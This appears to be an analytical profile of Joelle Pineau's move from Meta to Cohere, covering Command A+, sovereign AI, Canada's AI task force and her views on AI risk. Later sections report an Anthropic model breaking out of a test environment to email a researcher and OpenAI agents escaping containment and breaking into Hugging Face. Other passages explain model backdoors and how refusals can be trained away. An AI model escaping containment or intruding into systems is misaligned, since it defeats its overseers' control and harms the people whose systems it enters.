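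Pineau had left Meta by then, so the result is weak evidence about her own practice, but it is relevant to the idea that open weights bring transparency. The five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight others on average, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all finished in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

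*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data, which Pineau put first on her label, was also among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, along with computing. Of the companies the researchers approached, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 per cent the year before. These findings strengthen her case for a legal requirement, and Stanford University (2025) reported that governments urgently needed to act.

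Cohere, which Pineau joined in August 2025, was in the index in 2023 but not in 2024 or 2025, so it has no recent score to compare with Meta's. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as Cohere does, disclosed considerably more than the rest in 2025, but the index included only four of them, one of which was IBM, with a score of 95.

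## From Meta to Cohere: open models, national control and the risks she puts first, 2025–2026

On 1 April 2025 Pineau announced that she would leave Meta, writing that it was time to make room for others as the company prepared for its next chapter. At about the time she left, Zuckerberg began recruiting researchers in person for a new team to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches and then surpasses human intelligence. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, reported that Meta committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the effort. Pineau told him that she had other offers and chose Cohere because its business applications were interesting, it developed them responsibly, and it could afford to train large models. She also wanted to help a Canadian company succeed abroad.

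Cohere was a small company for its field. It announced Pineau's appointment on the same day as US$500 million of new funding at a valuation of US$6.8 billion, when OpenAI was reportedly worth US$300 billion. Zeff (2025), in *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau*, wrote that Cohere's models had fallen behind the best and that its business had not grown as much as its competitors'. Pineau took charge of the company's research, including Cohere Labs, a non-profit arm that works with outside researchers and publishes much of its work.

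### Two versions of Llama 4

Four days after Pineau's announcement, Meta released Llama 4, and people soon began to argue about one of its scores. A Llama 4 model called Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation and released a different one for download, so outsiders could not reproduce the result. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the site tested it, a comparison that was possible only because Meta had released the weights.

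At the end of April, researchers at Cohere and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They reported that the site had let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 before launching Llama 4. Henderson and colleagues had described the same problem of reporting only the best runs in 2017. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each rating by about 10 points, the best would score about 20 points above its true level, so a company could rise in the rankings without improving its model.

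Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so its researchers were not neutral, and the site's operators disputed parts of the paper. Pineau joined the company more than three months later. She does not appear to have had a role in Llama 4 either. Hemmadi credits FAIR with helping to develop the first generation of Llama, and a separate group built Llama 2 and 3.

Meta's policy on releases has since wavered. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Its next flagship model, Muse Spark, followed in April 2026, and in May the Canadian business site The Logic wrote that Meta and OpenAI had "increasingly clammed up". In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Pineau had said in 2023, when asked, that she did not know whether Meta would still be releasing its models in five years.

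### Command A+

Cohere became more open over the same period. It had published the weights of earlier Command models for non-commercial use only. On 20 May 2026 it released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In *Cohere bets open sourcing AI models will help drive growth*, Hemmadi (2026) described it as Cohere's most capable model and its first fully open-source one. TIME credited Pineau's leadership for the company's open releases, though Cohere's announcement quoted only a co-founder, Nick Frosst.

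Command A+ has 218 billion weights but uses only about 25 billion of them at a time (24 billion according to Cohere's announcement). It is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many smaller networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the machine has to keep all the weights loaded. The weights would take up 436 gigabytes at two bytes each, but only 109 at half a byte each. That fits on two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors, so a hospital could run the model on one ordinary server.

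The table shows what Cohere shared, according to its announcement, Cohere (2026), and its technical page for the model, Cohere.

| Part of the model | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, free to download |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, with no limit on users or purposes |
| Instructions for running it | Yes |
| Training data | Broad categories: public text and images, Cohere's own and computer-generated data, and data it bought. The page also points to the public summary that EU law requires |
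| Training methods | The names of the main techniques, without settings |
| Training code | None listed |

Cohere calls the model open source, but in Pineau's strict sense it is open weight, because nobody could repeat the training from what Cohere released. The same was true of Llama 2. However, Cohere's Apache 2.0 license doesn't include the conditions that critics of Llama 2 disliked most, including the ban on using Llama 2 to train competing models.

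The licence is also somewhat at odds with Pineau's complaint in 2023 that ordinary software licences gave users of AI models too little protection over copyright. Apache 2.0 is one of those licences, and software released under it comes "as is". Paying customers can negotiate better terms with Cohere, but people who just download the weights don't get them. Pineau does not appear to have explained whether she changed her mind or accepted the licence that customers know best.

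Frosst openly gave a commercial motive, saying Cohere was confident that letting people use the model and build on it would "result in more business for us". Cohere can charge for installing the model, connecting it to other software, adding search tools and running it on Cohere's own computers. Cohere therefore has a reason to keep releasing models that does not depend on anyone's commitment to open science, but only as long as free models bring in paying customers. The French company Mistral has a similar strategy.

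In June 2026 Pineau discussed a second open release, North Mini Code, on the podcast AI Inside. The name comes from North, Cohere's system for building AI agents.

Command A+ scored just under 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability. That was about level with Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose weights were already public, according to The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*. On the marginal-risk test that Pineau and her co-authors proposed in 2024, a release that roughly matches an existing open model probably adds little danger. But a general index does not measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and two models with the same score may differ a good deal on either. Command A+ had also improved unevenly on its predecessor, rising from 3 to 25 per cent on a difficult test of working at a computer's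 command line, a skill that agents need.

Cohere also overstated what openness can guarantee. In its announcement, the company promised "zero hidden backdoors" because customers have full visibility of the model. A backdoor here would be a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. Customers can see all 218 billion numbers in the model, but nobody can tell from looking at them what it will do in every situation. Testing helps, but to find a backdoor they would have to guess the phrase. When reporters asked about Chinese models in May, Pineau told the news agency AFP that any developer could make a model insert malicious code into the software it writes. Her advice, which applies to Cohere's models too, was that customers should take precautions wherever a model comes from.

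### Control over the off switch

Cohere's main argument for running a model privately is "sovereign AI". For a country, this means building and running AI without depending on a foreign supplier. For a company or hospital, it means keeping control of its data and the systems it relies on. Pineau told TIME in August 2026 that a customer who uses somebody else's hosted model always risks losing it. The supplier may raise the price, suffer a breakdown or get into a dispute with a government. "No one can build a resilient business based on that," she said.

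She had a recent example from June, when the US government, citing national security, forced the American company Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Pineau appeared on AI Inside a few days later, and the episode's notes summarise her view that the shutdown was a wake-up call for anyone who depended on a single provider. The French edition of AFP's October report on Cohere, Boursorama's *IA* (2026), used the same order to illustrate Europe's lack of control over its AI.

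She had made this argument on 13 April, two months before the shutdown, in video evidence to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) in Ottawa. She said a customer could run Cohere's models entirely on its own premises, so that not even Cohere could see the customer's data. She distinguished three kinds of data worth protecting: personal records, information that gives a business a competitive advantage, and new information that AI produces. For example, an agent that studies an industry and drafts an investment strategy creates something valuable, and she wanted Canadians to control it.

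Michel Richer of Bell, a telephone company that partners with Cohere, gave the same committee a two-part test. Nobody abroad should be able to see Canada's data or switch off its systems. Suppose a Montreal hospital installs Command A+ on its own server to summarise doctors' notes.

| What the hospital depends on | Who controls it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' records | The hospital | Hackers or careless staff could expose them |
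| Its copy of the model | The hospital, because nobody can withdraw it | Cohere could stop releasing newer versions |
| The processors | The hospital owns them, but a US company, Nvidia, supplies them | Washington could block replacements |
| Training of the next model | Cohere, in a Canadian data centre run by a US company | A dispute could delay it |

The hospital passes both parts of Richer's test as long as its server lasts, and a foreign government could hurt it only slowly. That is a substantial advantage over relying on a hosted model, which can suddenly become unavailable.

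Raquel Dancho, a Conservative MP, questioned Pineau about the last row. The federal government had awarded Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, and Cohere had used the American company CoreWeave. Pineau replied that no Canadian-owned company could have built the cluster at the time. She added that Cohere used it for research and training, not to serve customers, so customers' records should not be there. Dancho then asked about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies, even data stored abroad. Pineau deferred to experts but said that the law did not bypass legal process. That is true, but the worry is that the process would take place in an American court.

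Giving customers control over the off switch has a drawback that Pineau has not discussed in these interviews. Critics of open weights complain that nobody can recall a released model, and this is what Cohere's customers are buying. Washington could withdraw Anthropic's models only because Anthropic ran them on computers it controlled. That power hurt customers needlessly if the order was mistaken, but it was a safeguard if a model really was dangerous, and neither Cohere nor Ottawa would have it over Command A+. Pineau reportedly used the phrase "sovereignty is safety" in her advice to the task force that was preparing Canada's AI strategy. That is largely right for the hospital, which wants its system to keep working, but less true for people whom a stranger might harm with the same weights.

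Pineau recommends early release to discover harms, but customers' privacy limits what Cohere can learn this way. The company says that in most cases it has no access to what customers type, so it would have to rely on them to report problems.

### Does the model have to be Canadian?

A hospital that runs Google's Gemma or a Chinese open-weight model on its own server has the same control over its records and its copy of the model as one that runs Command A+. The argument about the off switch therefore supports using open weights from any country. Pineau needs further reasons to justify supporting a Canadian developer, and she gave the committee several.

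She said that building the model was the hardest part of the system and that only Canada, the United States, China and France had companies able to do it at a global scale. Companies cannot withdraw weights they have already released, but foreign companies may stop releasing new ones, as Meta's wavering shows. A country that can train its own models could use those instead. This is a sound argument for maintaining that ability, though it does not establish how much Ottawa should spend on it.

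She also mentioned language and culture. Cohere and Pineau's institute, Mila, are working together to improve how models handle Quebec French, and she said in Mila's announcement that AI was most valuable when it reflected the people and institutions it served. A Canadian developer has more reason than an American one to fix errors in Quebec French, but anybody can fine-tune an open model on local text, so Canada would not need its own model just to handle the dialect well.

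Pineau also gave an economic reason, telling the committee that Canadian productivity lagged about 30 per cent behind that of some other G7 countries and that Canadian companies should earn a share of the revenue from closing the gap. That is an argument about industrial policy, and there may be a good one, but it has nothing to do with whether AI is safe.

National support could also work against the variety of models that she wants. In her advice to the task force, she asked the government to support open-source technology to help "break the monopoly of AI". Cohere gives the world one more independent developer, which should reduce the risk that every system shares the same weakness. But if the Canadian government treats Cohere as its champion, it may encourage ministries, banks and hospitals all to buy from the company, and they would then share the faults of Cohere's models instead of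 OpenAI's.

### Advice to the government

The Canadian government appointed its AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025 to advise on a new national strategy. In its list *AI Strategy Task Force*, Canada's industry department (ISED) places Pineau in the group on safe AI and public trust, with Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, and Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, gave the task force 30 days and called the exercise a "national sprint".

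Critics objected to the task force's speed and membership. The open letter *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025) called the approach to consultation "deeply misguided". Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that the task force was "skewed towards industry voices", according to Darpan Magazine. She thought the risks to culture, the environment and workers deserved more attention.

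The members of Pineau's group gave the government quite different advice. The table draws on *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, in which a reporter for BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, summarised all 348 pages.

| Member | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Pineau | Support open-source technology; tackle public hostility to AI; create data trusts |
| Owen | Extend the online-harms bill to AI platforms; set up a digital safety commission to investigate complaints; make human review of important automated decisions compulsory |
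| Wells | Set "red lines" for uses that are too risky; require a person to supervise agents in critical work; appoint an independent regulator |

The data trusts Pineau proposes would let developers use private data, such as medical records, under controlled conditions. A trust might hold records from ten hospitals, let an approved company train a model on them inside a secure system, and check that no patient's details leaked. Her proposal is more specific than most advice about data. It could help researchers who can't get such records now, though Cohere would also be an obvious applicant.

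Pineau wrote that without trust "we will face a backlash and many of the investments will be lost". A government can deal with public hostility either by persuading people that AI is safer than they think, or by making AI safer and giving them somewhere to complain when it goes wrong. Owen and Wells proposed ways to do the second. When an MP asked Pineau about trust in April, she talked about education, help for workers during the change, and proof that AI improves productivity. These would help employees more than, say, someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system.

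Osman (2026), in *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations*, reported that several members wanted the government to address risks to individual citizens in its coming bills on online harms and privacy. Pineau preferred to leave most regulation to existing bodies. She told the Commons committee that rules should depend on the level of risk and the sector, so that a health regulator would oversee AI in hospitals and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banks. She also said the rules should match international standards. Companies often comply already, she said, but find it a burden to prove this separately in every country.

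Sector regulators are well placed to judge the hospital's system because they already know how a bad summary can harm a patient. They are much less useful against someone who downloads an open model to commit fraud, because a fraudster doesn't belong to a regulated sector. A rule about the model itself might apply to the developer before the release. Pineau proposed one such rule in 2024, a legally required list of ingredients for AI models, but she did not repeat the idea in her evidence to the committee.

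She also told MPs that developers could build guardrails into a model and add further protection through the way they install it. On an "air-gapped" server, which has no connection to outside networks, a hidden instruction could not make an agent email patients' records to a stranger, though it could still make the agent alter them. The guardrails work only for customers who want to keep them. Five weeks after she spoke, Cohere publicly released the weights of Command A+. OpenAI's experiments with its own open model had already shown that someone with the weights can easily train refusals away.

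The government published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. It pledged safe, reliable and sovereign AI, and a fund to take stakes in promising AI companies. These pledges broadly fit Pineau's advice, but much of the task force wanted the same things, and nobody could trace the pledges to her.

### Ottawa becomes a shareholder

Pineau's third recommendation to MPs, after better infrastructure and risk-based rules, was that Ottawa should become "the first and best customer of Canadian AI". Cohere already had an agreement with the federal government to explore uses of AI in the public service and a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency. BetaKit's *Cohere to open third Canadian office in Ottawa* reports that Cohere was also working with the defence company Thales on systems for the navy. Pineau was open about her employer, and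 the committee had invited her as Cohere's representative, but her advice would bring the company business.

Another task-force member, Patrick Pichette, had a more direct conflict. He is a partner at Inovia Capital, an investor in Cohere, and he advised the government to support national champions "such as" Cohere. In November 2026 The Logic reported that MPs had questioned him about his ties to the company. BetaKit's summary of Pineau's own submission includes no request that names Cohere.

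MPs also wanted to know whether Cohere would stay Canadian. When Pineau testified, newspapers were reporting merger talks between Cohere and a German company, Aleph Alpha. Dancho asked her to promise that Cohere would remain Canadian-owned and headquartered in Canada. Pineau said that it was not her role to comment. The next day she wrote on X that Canada was Cohere's home and that "we will always remain headquartered here", as BetaKit reported. She did not address ownership, and a company can keep its headquarters in Toronto under foreign owners.

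Later that month Cohere announced a deal to acquire Aleph Alpha, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and the support of the Canadian and German governments. In October, Prime Minister Mark Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion to buy a share of the company (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Cohere was seeking C$7 billion in all, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The merger was still in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*.

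In BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*, Solomon said the investment gave Canadians "a seat at the table". If Ottawa pays the full C$1.6 billion at that valuation, it will own only about 4.5 per cent. The lead investor is Schwarz Group, a German retailer, and the others include Nvidia and a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Foreign shareholders are awkward for a company that sells national control, though they don't make the hospital's server any less private.

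The conditions on Ottawa's investment may matter more than the shares. Global News reports in *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* that Ottawa will pay in stages and that Cohere has promised to stay headquartered and incorporated in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs, commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

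The federal government is now a customer of Cohere, is becoming a part-owner, and also writes its rules, so strict safety rules could lower the value of the government's own investment. Pineau has an interest too, as a senior officer of a company whose main selling point is sovereignty. These interests don't make her argument wrong, and the Anthropic shutdown would support it no matter who made it. But a government deciding how much to spend on sovereign AI should also consult people who don't sell it.

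### "ROI over AGI"

In May 2026, Pineau gave AFP her plainest account of which risks matter, in an interview that The Star ran as *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*. She said Cohere spent little time talking about AGI and had a slogan, "ROI over AGI", where ROI means return on investment. She said some people had "essentially made people scared of AI" when they could have spent the time on current safety problems, and she named job disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security. She called people's fears for their livelihoods completely legitimate.

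Pineau already held this view at Meta, where she said in 2024 that many catastrophic scenarios were too abstract for rigorous science. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, had also dismissed debates about human extinction, in Fortune's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction* (2023). Pineau joked to AFP that Cohere might get "a lot more air time" if it warned of doom as its rivals did. But Cohere sells to banks and hospitals, so it also has a commercial reason to sound calm.

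The slogan describes Cohere's aim and is little guide to what its models might be able to do. Pineau told Hemmadi in 2025 that the main research problems, such as making models larger and training them with reinforcement learning, were similar whether or not a company wanted to build superintelligence. If so, a company that never mentions AGI may develop many of the same abilities as one that talks about it constantly. For now Cohere's models are well behind the strongest, which limits the good or harm they can do, but its new funding is supposed to help narrow the gap.

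At the April hearing Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Pineau whether she shared the fears of Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who founded Mila and has warned that people could lose control of AI. She said that she and Bengio had taken different research paths. One could imagine all kinds of hypothetical risks, she said, but building large models had led her to favour an approach based on measurable risks, which had worked in the car, nuclear and aviation industries. Earlier she had told the committee that some attempts at AI regulation amounted to trying "to regulate the future".

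Those industries are a more awkward example than they seem, because nuclear engineers have to work out in advance what could go wrong, including a meltdown, and a regulator must approve the plant before it opens. The organiser of the 2023 protest against Meta wanted much the same for AI.

A risk-based approach can also put rare problems ahead of common ones. Suppose one fault has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing C$1 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing C$10 billion. The expected loss is C$100,000 a year from the first and C$1 million from the second, so the rare fault deserves more attention. An aircraft engineer can estimate such small chances from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two engines fails on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on one flight in 100 million. A language model has no parts with known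 failure rates. Pineau is right that this makes estimates of AI catastrophe unreliable, but it also means that nobody can show the chance is negligible.

### After the summer of 2026

Some of the evidence had come up at the hearing itself, minutes before Ste-Marie's question, when another MP, Michael Guglielmin, described a model that Anthropic had announced the week before. In a safety test, it had broken out of a closed environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. Guglielmin asked Bell and the telephone company Telus about it, so Pineau did not have to respond.

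That summer, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts Command A+. OpenAI paused part of its development work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international system that could slow development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

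The break-in only partly supports Pineau's view of AI risk. It was an attack on infrastructure, one of the three risks she had called real, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. But the attackers were AI agents doing something their developer had not intended, which is a small example of the loss of control that Bengio fears. By her own standard, loss of control is now something researchers can study and measure. The break-in also weakens her complaint that people who warned about it were wasting time, because OpenAI might have contained its agents better if it had taken such warnings more seriously.

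Gomez answered for Cohere on 15 September, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to relax competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez called the risks real but said a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be left in charge of them. He wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, with advice from industry and coordination between countries. Smaller companies have good reason to distrust an agreement among the largest ones, which could use it to protect their lead. But Gomez's objection to self-regulation does not rule out a slowdown imposed by governments.

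Pineau does not appear to have responded publicly to the break-in or the petition. Her interview with TIME appeared in late August, but the danger she described was losing access to a model. Cohere has spent money on the risks she ranks first. It has appointed its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo, and bought Aisle, a Czech start-up that uses AI for cybersecurity. These steps should make it harder for intruders to get into customers' systems. But Cohere's own agents already have access to those systems and permission to act in them. In June, the host of AI Inside asked Pineau what stops one of these agents from behaving badly.
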